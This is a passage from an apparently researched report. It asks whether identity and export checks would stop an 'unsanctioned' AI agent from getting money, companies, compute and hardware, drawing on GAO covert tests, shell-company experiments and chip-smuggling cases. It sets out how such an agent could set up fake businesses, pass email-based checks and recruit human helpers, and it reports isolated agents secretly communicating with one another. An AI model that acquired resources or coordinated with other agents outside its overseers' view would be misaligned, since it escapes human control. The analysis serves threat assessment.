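New York instead passed a law aimed at 3D printers themselves, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. It could force manufacturers to equip printers sold in the state with technology that blocks gun parts. California passed a similar law a few months later, but its main requirement can't start until ASTM, an organisation that writes technical standards, has acted (Udinmwen, 2026,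 *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

Critics doubt that the technology will work and worry about privacy and constitutional rights. A printer may let gun parts through or block ordinary machine parts by mistake. California's law also exempts existing printers. Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that there are now more than three million 3D printers worldwide, up from about 30,000 in 2012, so plenty of older machines would still be available.

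A printer with this technology would block a recognised gun part whether the user was a licensed dealer, a teenager or an AI agent, which helps when the customer's identity is false. The new American policy on benchtop DNA machines relies on a similar idea. But software can only block the shapes it recognises, and most of the hardware an unsanctioned agent might want looks nothing like a gun.

The laws may also do little about orders placed with a parts service, because they regulate the sale of printers in two states, and a customer there can order a part from a company whose machines are elsewhere. That company would have to rely on its own rules and on whoever looks at the file.

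### Shirts nobody had read

Companies that print books, posters and clothing on demand have even less reason to ask what an order is for, because the goods are rarely dangerous. They mainly worry about illegal or offensive content. A 2013 case shows how much of this business could run without anyone looking at the product.

Solid Gold Bomb, a small company, sold T-shirts on Amazon with variations on the British wartime slogan "Keep Calm and Carry On". Its founder, Michael Fowler, wrote software that combined words from long lists and turned the results into product listings. The company printed a shirt only when somebody ordered it, so it could offer a huge range without paying for stock. The possible combinations of words, styles, colours and sizes ran well into the millions, according to Consumerist's *Company Pulls T-Shirts From Site Because Pro-Domestic Violence Slogans Are Simply Awful*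 (2013).

Some of the slogans encouraged rape and violence against women. According to Gizmodo, the company said a script had generated them from hundreds of thousands of dictionary words. Amazon removed the listings after people complained. Fowler apologised and called the episode a "computer error of my creation".

Neither the company nor Amazon seems to have read the slogans before putting them on sale. A person would have had to handle the shirt to print and pack it, and could have noticed the slogan then, but only after a customer had placed an order. The script was very simple by today's standards. An AI agent could write better slogans, design the artwork and answer customers' emails, and its products would be much less likely to attract complaints.

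An unsanctioned agent could use such a business to pay for computing power, selling printed goods without renting a warehouse or handling stock. It would still need an account in somebody's name and a way to receive the money, so identity checks by the platform and the bank would matter more than anything the printer asked. It would also have to find customers in a crowded market.

Soon after the public noticed the shirt, Amazon removed Fowler's company from its site, orders fell sharply, and the business closed, according to Promo Marketing's *Industry Reactions to Offensive T-shirt That Shut Down Screen Printer*. That example would frighten anyone who depends on such a business for a living. But an agent selling under an invented name would lose an account and any money in it, and could try to open another.

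## How often do false customers pass checks made by people?

An agent that opened an account under an invented name would face the same checks as a human fraudster. Nobody knows how often fraudsters pass these checks, because companies can count only the ones they catch. Covert tests give better evidence, because the testers know the customer is false. In the main tests, many false customers got what they asked for, often because nobody checked their story with anyone else.

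### Licences for companies that didn't exist

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, has run three of these tests involving radioactive materials. Hospitals and builders use the materials in ordinary equipment, but terrorists could spread them with explosives. A buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over licensing.

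*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes the first test. GAO created two companies that existed only on paper, then applied to the NRC for one licence and to a state for another. An NRC examiner phoned to ask for corrections, including a promise to bring the machines back to the company's office between jobs. The investigators made the promise, although the company had no office. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied, without a visit from the NRC. The state's examiner said she would inspect the office before approving anything, so GAO withdrew that application.

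GAO then sent two sellers a falsified copy of the licence that appeared to allow much larger purchases. Both agreed to sell, and one offered twice as many machines as GAO had asked for, at a volume discount. A representative of one seller later said that his company didn't confirm licences with the NRC.

The NRC suspended its licensing programme while it worked out what to fix. It also stopped assuming applicants were acting in good faith, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

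GAO tried again with three invented companies (*Nuclear Security*, 2016). This time it rented an empty space for each company but did nothing to make them look like working businesses. Officials visited all three, and their questions led them to refuse two of the licences. The third official accepted the company's assurances and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. Two sellers then agreed to supply more material than the licence allowed. The state later found that the official who issued the licence hadn't followed all its procedures, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

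Since 2019 the NRC has required officials to visit every applicant they don't already know. This would be a serious obstacle to an AI agent, which would need a human helper to show the inspector around.

In the third test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators sent sellers forged licences instead of applying for real ones. Two American sellers shipped the material, and GAO refused both parcels on delivery. A third seller, based abroad, checked with the state that had supposedly issued the licence. The state recognised the forgery and called the FBI. American rules didn't require the seller to check, and GAO points out that the seller had a financial interest in not doing so.

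Three orders are too few to estimate a failure rate. GAO also didn't try to buy the largest quantities, for which sellers must confirm the licence with the regulator or on an official system. It recommended requiring the same check for the smaller but still dangerous quantities it had bought.

The NRC agreed that sellers should confirm these licences but saw no need for an emergency order. It argued that GAO had considered how much harm an attack could do but not how likely one was. In March 2024 its commissioners tied 2–2 on a proposed rule, and by March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action, according to GAO.

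### Sellers with no duty to ask

GAO also tested sellers who had no legal duty to check their customers. Kutz (2009), in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, reports that investigators used a front company and invented names to seek 12 types of military goods and dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses). They bought ten, including night-vision equipment and body armour, and borrowed another. They decided not to buy the last because it cost more than $7,500, but the seller confirmed that they could have bought it without any verification.

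Kutz doesn't report any refusals. He also doesn't say how many sellers the investigators approached, so we can't treat this as a failure rate of 100%.

American law restricted exports of these goods but let sellers supply domestic buyers without investigating them. Some sellers had made their own rules, but these didn't help much. One seller's policy was to ask for military identification, but it didn't. Another noticed that the billing and delivery addresses were different and phoned the card company, then assumed the customer was genuine because the card was valid. A third searched public records for the fictitious customer and found nothing suspicious. The company that lent GAO two military radios offered the undercover investigator a job selling them.

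GAO then mailed dummy versions of some items abroad, and the parcels left the United States without inspection. Officials told GAO that they couldn't search every package.

### Thousands of requests for a secret company

A much larger experiment tested firms that set up companies for other people. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for *shell companies*, which do no business of their own but can own property and hold bank accounts. Most shell companies are legal. Under international rules, the authorities must be able to find out who controls them. In practice, this depends on the firm asking its customer for identity documents.

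The researchers invented 21 consultants who wanted to buy a company and cared about confidentiality. They randomly assigned each firm a version of the email to test whether a change in the customer affected the answer. They counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. They never bought a company, so some firms that offered one without asking for documents might have asked for them later.

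The firms didn't ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Findley and colleagues also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer without identification. In the international sample, 8.4% of emails led to such an offer, so the customer would have to approach about 12 firms (1 divided by 0.084).

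The customer would need about 25 attempts in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. This surprised the researchers, because rich countries often accuse tax havens of helping people hide money. Cost doesn't seem to explain the difference, since developing countries did better than rich ones. Regulation probably matters more, since several countries that regulate these firms had nearly perfect records. The United States didn't license them, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified documents.

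Firms mostly didn't become more careful when the customer looked riskier. In the international sample, 8.7% of firms offered a consultant from a low-risk country such as Norway a company without asking for identification, and 8.9% did the same for a consultant who worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption. Firms were also less likely to ask the second consultant for certified documents. They were more cautious about a customer whose details suggested a link to terrorist financing, but 5.4% still offered him a company without asking for identification.

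Mentioning possible penalties from the international standard-setter made no clear difference. But when the email mentioned that the US tax authority enforced disclosure rules, the share of American firms offering a company without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%.

About half of the emails in the international sample, and 77% of those in the American one, got no answer. Firms might have been quietly rejecting suspicious customers, in which case the checks would be working much better than the replies suggest. To test this, the researchers asked the firms that had never replied whether they were still in business. More than 90% didn't answer that either, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with the customer.

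### Did stricter rules help?

Many governments tightened their rules on company ownership over the next decade. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the first experiment with a second round of about 5,400 requests in 2020 and 2021:

| What the firm did | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
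| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company without identification | 8.7% | 10% |

(The published figures don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Refusals rose by four percentage points, but this does not clearly show that stricter rules worked. The share of firms offering a company without identification also rose slightly, and the share asking for certified documents fell by almost half. If refusals had risen because firms had become better at recognising bad customers, firms should have refused risky customers more often than safe ones, but they still made little distinction between the two. The two rounds also used different lists of firms, so the researchers are cautious about all these changes.

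Some of the new rules didn't require anyone to check what customers said. Several governments had created public registers of company owners but accepted whatever the owners declared. The British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025, after both experiments had finished.

In the first round, firms in countries with stricter laws tended to comply more, which is some evidence that laws matter. Findley and colleagues call the relationship relatively strong, but differences in the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance between countries.

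Banks would be a bigger obstacle to an AI agent than firms that set up companies, because other sellers rely on banks to have identified their customers. The same researchers set up 12 real shell companies and sought accounts for them from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Signs of terrorist financing made banks more likely to refuse or not reply. Otherwise, the customer's risk made almost no difference to how willing banks were to open an account. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't say that these had to identify the company's real owner.

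These experiments took place by email, which an AI agent can write as well as most people. They didn't test how the same firms would have behaved on a video call.

### Does it help to see a face?

People are bad at matching a stranger to a photograph. In a 2014 study, David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. In another comparison they did no better than students, and more experienced officers weren't more accurate.

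AI has made false photos and documents easier to produce. In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned banks about *deepfakes*, realistic images, video or audio made with AI. Banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often in identity documents that criminals had used to get past identity checks. Banks often found the false documents only when they rechecked existing customers' files.

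Companies that sell identity checks publish many alarming figures about false customers. One of them, Entrust, reported a deepfake attempt every five minutes in 2024. That is about 105,000 a year, but we can't tell how serious this is without knowing how many checks Entrust made. The figure also covers only attempts that somebody noticed, and Entrust benefits if its customers are worried.

Estimates of invented identities at banks have similar problems. Fraudsters often mix real and made-up personal details to create someone who doesn't exist. In 2019 the Federal Reserve cited an estimate by ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company, that conventional systems failed to flag 85% to 95% of these applicants. But ID Analytics used its own methods to decide which applicants were probably invented. If it mistook real people for invented ones, the conventional systems would have looked worse than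 they were. No covert test of banks seems to have measured the failure rate directly.

A video meeting can make a false story more convincing. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, suspected that a message about a secret transaction was a scam. The employee then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everybody else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

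Arup's employee was checking whether an instruction was genuine, rather than a customer, but a familiar or plausible face can convince a seller too. If the employee had contacted head office before making the transfers, the fraud would probably have failed.

### Hired after an interview

North Korean workers have repeatedly got remote jobs at American companies under false names, even though employers usually check new employees more closely than sellers check new customers.

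In July 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognise online scams, reported that it had hired a software engineer who was using a real American's stolen identity. It had interviewed the applicant four times by video, and its background check found no problems because the identity belonged to a real person. The company became suspicious when its security software detected malware on the new employee's laptop.

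In July 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for her part in a scheme that placed North Korean workers at 309 American companies using 68 stolen identities. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in another case. Prosecutors say two Americans helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, including some in cybersecurity, across 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). The average was about $43,000 per company, so many of the workers probably kept their jobs for months. The department also searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices that it says North Korean workers were using.

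On 28 October the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering millions of dollars in cryptocurrency for North Korean companies (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because nobody knows how many North Koreans applied and were rejected. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. This shows that some employers catch a lot of them, but Amazon couldn't count the ones it missed.

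Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers with little technical skill were relying on its Claude models to pass job interviews and then do the work. The workers still provided a human face, and people in the United States received the laptops. An AI agent acting alone would need substitutes for both.

### Why do people miss false customers?

A careful check can lose a seller the sale. The seller who offered GAO a volume discount therefore had a reason not to ask whether the buyer was real, and an employee who earns commission may have a stronger reason.

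But the experiments give only mixed support to this explanation. In *Global Shell Games*, some customers offered extra money to keep their identities confidential. With this offer, the share of firms asking for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%, which the researchers took as evidence that money encouraged firms to break the rules. But the share offering a company with no identification also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though that drop could have been due to chance. Some firms may have found the offer suspicious and not replied.

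The researchers gave their companies annual revenues of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, but banks weren't noticeably keener on the companies with larger revenues either. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, think habit and routine may explain this better. A bank employee who follows the same procedure for every customer will pay little attention to either the risk or the likely profit.

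Routine could also explain what happened at the NRC in 2007. The examiner found several mistakes in GAO's application and had them corrected, but didn't find out whether the company had an office. A former president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules against money laundering, similarly complained that most banks make sure customers have filled in the forms but "don't focus on the real risks".

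Even a conscientious reviewer has a difficult job, because nearly all customers are honest. Suppose 10 of a company's 100,000 customers are false, and its reviewers catch 90% of the false customers and wrongly suspect only 1% of the honest ones. They will catch nine false customers but also suspect about 1,000 honest ones. After clearing more than 100 honest customers for every false one they catch, reviewers may reasonably expect the next suspicious customer to be honest too.

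People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. False customers may be much rarer than 1 in 100.

A company can reduce this problem by occasionally sending its reviewers known false customers, as some airports test their screeners with images of weapons. This gives the reviewers practice and lets the company measure how many they miss. Few sellers of ordinary goods are likely to pay for it unless a regulator requires it.

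Many of the failures happened for the simpler reason that the checker examined a document without asking its supposed issuer about it. The sellers in GAO's 2022 test could have read the forged licences carefully and still shipped the material. GAO had a similar result when it tested public health insurance. It reported that seven of eight fictitious people who had first applied for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, got subsidised cover. Two of the applicants had sent false documents when officials asked for evidence.

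Confirming customers' claims worked much better in the radioactive-material tests. One seller asked the issuer about a licence and found that it was forged. Across the 2007 and 2016 tests, officials visited or planned to visit four invented companies, and only one of them got a licence. These numbers are small, but they are the best evidence here that a stricter check can stop a false customer.

Asking the issuer helps less when the identity is stolen, because the issuer will truthfully confirm that the person exists. KnowBe4's background check failed for this reason. To discover the theft, somebody has to contact the identity's real owner, using details that didn't come from the applicant. A DNA supplier might do this before shipping a dangerous sequence, but a company selling a $50 circuit board or an hour of computing time would struggle to justify the cost.

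## What do sanctions-evasion cases show about checks on hardware sales?

Smugglers have put far more money into getting past hardware sellers' checks than any covert tester has. *Export controls* require a government licence to send certain goods abroad, and *sanctions* forbid dealings with particular countries, companies or people. Both depend heavily on sellers knowing who will end up with the goods. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep its best AI chips out of China, and Western governments have tried to keep their electronics out of Russian weapons. Large quantities of both seem to have arrived anyway. But the main chip-smuggling schemes relied on people, companies and warehouses, which an AI agent wouldn't automatically have.

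### What an exporter has to ask

An American company selling hardware abroad has to establish what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and how they will use it. The answers determine whether the company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. It rarely needs one for an ordinary laptop, but it does for an advanced AI chip going to China.

The bureau's standing guidance lets an exporter rely on a customer's answers without investigating them unless it sees a *red flag*, such as a buyer who can't explain why it needs the product. The exporter must look into any red flag before shipping. As under the 2024 cloud proposal, it can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

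A buyer with a plausible story faces little scrutiny under these duties, because the seller has to investigate only if something looks wrong. A good *front company*, which buys on behalf of a hidden party, looks like a normal customer.

The bureau asks for much more when the chips are going to China. Until January 2026, it presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell China anything as powerful as Nvidia's H200. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. To qualify, an exporter has to meet a list of conditions. Some protect American supply. For example, the chips sent to China can add up to no more than half the computing power of the same product sold in the United States. Others concern the customer:

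| What the exporter must provide | Who supplies the information | Does the rule require an outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance | The exporter | Yes, by an independent American laboratory |
| The buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures | The buyer | No |
| Names of remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places | The buyer or another party to the sale | No |
| Physical security at the buyer's site | The exporter | No |
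| Confirmation that the chips aren't for military or weapons use | The exporter | No |

The laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and can't have a financial stake in the sale, but no similarly independent party has to visit the buyer. The rule's introduction calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures, but its conditions only require the exporter to get a description of those procedures from the buyer and pass it on. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that barred parties won't get remote access, but it can do this by asking the buyer.

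The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what exporters certify, so it might catch a false description. How often it does will depend on how many people it assigns to checking. It expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each, which presumably covers filling in the form but not checking the answers.

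The conditions are also meant to keep out foreign armed forces, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies. An AI agent that rented eight of the exported chips under an invented name wouldn't be on any of those lists. It would face whatever identity check the buyer had described.

### Tighter rules later in 2026

In May the bureau reminded exporters that a company with a parent based in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips, even if the company itself is somewhere else (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). This had been the law since November 2023, so the reminder suggests that some exporters had not been checking who their customers' parent companies were.

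The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), went further by requiring chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their indirect owners. It also restricts large-scale remote rental. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. The rule exempts companies based in the United States if the exporter reports certain details.

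The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the requirement that foundries presume an advanced chip is restricted, which removed much of the doubt about whether that requirement still applied. It also gave some foreign designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

All of this gives exporters more reason to ask who owns a customer. That question can expose a Chinese company hiding behind a subsidiary, but it wouldn't expose an AI agent using an honest American firm's account.

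### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 American prosecutors announced an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Hao Global, a small Houston company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in October, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips.

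Prosecutors also charged the owner of a New York technology company and the chief executive of a Virginia IT firm, the American arm of a large Chinese company. They allege buyers acting for the group misled sellers about who the customers were, and that the group gave false information to export officials. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

The announcement doesn't say what first made investigators suspicious, but it does say that Hao Global and its owner received more than $50 million in transfers from China. The banks had records of those payments, while the companies selling the chips had only the buyers' account of who wanted them. Each seller's know-your-customer check could therefore have gone smoothly even though the records of the whole scheme looked very odd.

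### Servers that had already gone

A much larger case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, the general manager of its Taiwan office, and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025 alone.

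The broker pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts over the scheme, which began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and that the Taiwan manager is still at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men.

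The manufacturer's compliance team audited the servers in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 of them. Prosecutors say the team was deceived and that the real servers had already gone to China. The broker then lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection in December, according to the indictment. The officer may not have believed him, since prosecutors brought charges three months later. They also had security camera recordings of the broker preparing for the visit.

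This result is discouraging because site visits were the most effective check in GAO's tests of radioactive-material licences. GAO's investigators had no help from inside the NRC, whereas here, if the charges are true, a member of the manufacturer's own board was working against its compliance team, and the people at the warehouse were expecting the auditors. A visit is better at exposing a company that doesn't exist than at exposing a real one whose managers are lying.

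The manufacturer had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 fine, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors didn't charge the co-founder in that case. A fine of that size would be a minor expense for a company whose customers spend billions.

### Sellers on the wrong side

Insiders appear in other cases too. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including Super Micro employees, over the sale of 130 Nvidia B300 servers. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). He is the first Nvidia employee known to face such charges. EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. A B300 server usually holds eight chips, so each server could run the large model in the earlier example.

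On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. They accuse him of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). The law relies on exporters to find out where their goods are going, but prosecutors say this exporter knew the servers were going to China.

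The smaller cases are mixed. Prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. EconoTimes reports that the buyer of record was a property company that had never completed a property deal. A salesperson might have asked why such a company needed AI chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three other people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

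Officials have started to look harder at Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips in these cases. In October, US officials reportedly pointed to gaps in how it investigates its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). At the end of November, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to its chief executive and board. House Democrats want to know whether the government mishandled an investigation into suspected diversion through Megaspeed, a Singapore company (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*).

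### How many chips got through?

Estimates of how many controlled AI chips are smuggled into China have risen quickly. In October 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, made a best guess of hundreds that year, or possibly a few thousand, and said that little information was available (CNAS, 2023). For 2024, CNAS estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S*, 2025). The range is wide because the researchers had to combine scattered public evidence with a statistical model.

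Epoch AI, a research group, has since added up specific allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025, they came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s. If that total and estimates of China's legal imports and domestic production are right, smuggled chips provided roughly a fifth of China's computing power.

Epoch AI warns that the true number could be higher or lower. Most of the allegations haven't been proved in court, and they don't include diversions that nobody has noticed. Epoch's separate estimate, based on reports about people reselling chips in China, uses parts of CNAS's work, so the two groups' agreement that smuggling is large isn't fully independent.

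Even the lowest estimate for 2024, 10,000 missing chips, gives little reason to expect sellers to notice an unsanctioned agent. A server with eight chips would add less than a thousandth to that total. Governments that can't tell whether 10,000 or 300,000 chips went missing in a year are unlikely to notice one server.

Even on these estimates, the controls have hindered China. It would presumably have bought far more of these chips if Nvidia had been free to sell them openly, and it has had to pay middlemen and accept unreliable deliveries. But controls that greatly hinder a country that wants millions of chips can have almost no effect on a buyer that wants eight.

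### Western parts in Russian weapons

The Russian cases involve cheaper components, closer to what a manufacturer of ordinary circuit boards would use. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems, many recovered in Ukraine. They found at least 450 kinds of foreign components, most from American companies.

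This discovery got a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence that sellers' checks had failed. Russia could have legally bought and stockpiled many of the parts before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most were ordinary electronics that any manufacturer might use. It is more troubling that at least 80 of the 450 kinds were subject to American export controls, but that doesn't show when Russia got them or from whom.

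Trade figures are more useful because they show what happened after the rules changed. Russia's imports of these goods fell sharply in the spring of 2022, then recovered as it found willing middlemen. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods important on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Imports of a broader group of components were down about 29%.

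The controls caused shortages for several months, but Russia got around most of the controls within about a year. Its buyers had government money, the support of intelligence services, and a strong wartime reason to keep trying. An AI agent that had to find new suppliers might also succeed eventually, but it would have far fewer resources.

### Did the controls make supply dearer?

Dollar figures can hide a fall in supply. Suppose Russia spent $100 million on 1 million components before the sanctions and $90 million afterwards. The $90 million would have bought 900,000 components at the old price, but only 600,000 if the price had risen by 50%.

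Prices seem to have risen a lot for Russian buyers. Economists at BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, compared what Chinese exporters charged Russian and other buyers for goods under Western export controls. Between 2021 and 2024, the average price rose by 87% for Russian buyers and by only 9% for the others. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings over this period but received 13% fewer.

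The price increase is good evidence that controls can work like a tax even when they don't stop the trade. Sellers willing to deal with Russia know it has fewer alternatives, and they charge for the risk. Some of the increase might reflect a shift to better products, or exporters taking advantage of wartime demand.

The effect of the markup depends on the product. Many chips in Russian weapons cost a few dollars, so doubling their price hardly affects the cost of a missile. AI chips are much more expensive. If an agent had to pay an 87% markup on the eight chips it rents in the earlier example, its annual bill would rise from $210,000 to about $393,000, which could ruin an agent that was barely covering its costs.

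However, Russia pays this markup because honest sellers turn it away. An agent that passed as an ordinary customer would pay the normal price. Controls can raise prices only for buyers whom sellers recognise, or who have to use middlemen because they expect to be recognised.

### What the court records leave out

Prosecuted cases are a poor guide to how often checks fail. Suppose 100 groups try to buy restricted chips and investigators catch four of them. The court records will look the same whether sellers turned away 80 groups and 20 succeeded, or sellers turned away only 5 and 95 succeeded.

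Sellers have little reason to publicise the customers they refused. They may not recognise a refusal as a prevented crime, because they often won't know whether the customer was a smuggler or had just made mistakes in the paperwork. Epoch AI's database also leaves out diversions that are known to have failed. So the public record contains many more failed checks than successful ones.

The known cases also leave out schemes that nobody discovered, and there may be many. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says that China has a long history of smuggling American technology and that this has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Even a scheme that investigators find may not end in a conviction. EconoTimes reviewed five American cases with 14 defendants in total, and in one of them a judge excluded key evidence.

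Missing refusals make the checks look worse than they are, and missing cases of successful smuggling make them look better. We can't say which gap is larger, so we can't use the cases to estimate what share of smugglers get through. They are still evidence that a check can fail for a long time. In the Super Micro case, more than two years passed between the alleged start of the scheme and the government's inspection.

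### Would an agent need a warehouse?

In all the main cases, people signed the forms, received the goods, met the inspectors and owned the companies that placed the orders. An AI agent could handle the emails and forms, but someone would have to take delivery of a server, install it and keep it powered.

The need for accomplices is a real obstacle, although court records may exaggerate it. Each accomplice might talk, make a mistake or appear on a security camera, so a scheme with many accomplices is more likely to end up in court. A scheme that used one helper and bought one server would be less likely to attract attention. The cases therefore show that big smuggling operations need many people, but not how few a small one would need.

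Accomplices may also be easier to find than the size of these schemes suggests. The people convicted or accused were mostly in business, and prosecutors say some were trying to increase sales. An agent with money could offer the same reward. A smuggler's accomplices usually know they are breaking export law and risk years in prison, but someone who received a legal delivery for an agent might run no such risk and would have less reason to refuse.

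The smugglers also had to get the hardware into a country where their customers couldn't legally buy it. Most unsanctioned agents wouldn't have this problem, because they could run on a server in any country where it was for sale. An American company that buys a server for an office in Ohio, for example, doesn't need an export licence.

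## Do people notice or refuse when the customer is an AI?

People often don't notice that they are dealing with an AI, at least in written exchanges, and sellers rarely have a reason to find out. In the best-documented refusal, a person reviewing computer code turned an AI agent away, apparently because of the code itself rather than because an AI had sent it.

The fraudsters, testers and smugglers described so far were all people, and an AI agent differs from them in several ways:

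| | Human fraudster | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | As many as time and staff allow | As many as its computing budget allows |
| Patience | Gets tired, bored or frightened | Can continue for days |
| Quality of writing | Varies, and is often poor in a foreign language | Usually fluent in many languages |
| Live voice and video | Has a real voice and face | Has to generate both |
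| Lawful identity | Has one, but may not want to use it | Has none |
| Bank access | Can open an account | Needs somebody else's account |
| Delivery address | Has one, or can collect a parcel | Needs a person at the address |
| Accomplices | Has to find people and trust them | Can work with other agents online, but needs people for physical tasks |

An agent has the advantage over a person in anything done in writing. In the first shell-company experiment, a customer would have needed about 12 attempts on average to get one offer without showing identification. Writing to 12 firms might take a person most of a day, while an agent could do it in minutes. AI may also be more persuasive. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated scam in which the scammer befriends a victim before asking for money. Participants trusted the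 chatbot more than the human scammer and were more likely to do what it asked.

A human fraudster has the advantage over an AI agent once a seller asks for something that exists outside the conversation. No experiment seems to have compared the two on identity, bank access or delivery addresses, but an AI can't legally hold a bank account or own a company, which answers much of the question. A careful fraudster also avoids using their own name, which narrows the gap, but they can still show their face to an inspector and sign for a parcel.

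The evidence about fraudsters therefore applies to AI agents more in some cases than in others. The results of the shell-company experiment probably apply almost unchanged, because an agent could have written every email in it. But an agent couldn't have met the officials who visited GAO's invented companies, or the auditors who counted servers in the Super Micro case.

AI agents can also help each other commit fraud. METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had worked out how to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). A human fraudster would struggle to recruit that many accomplices, but human accomplices could physically receive a parcel and these agents could not.

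### Can people tell?

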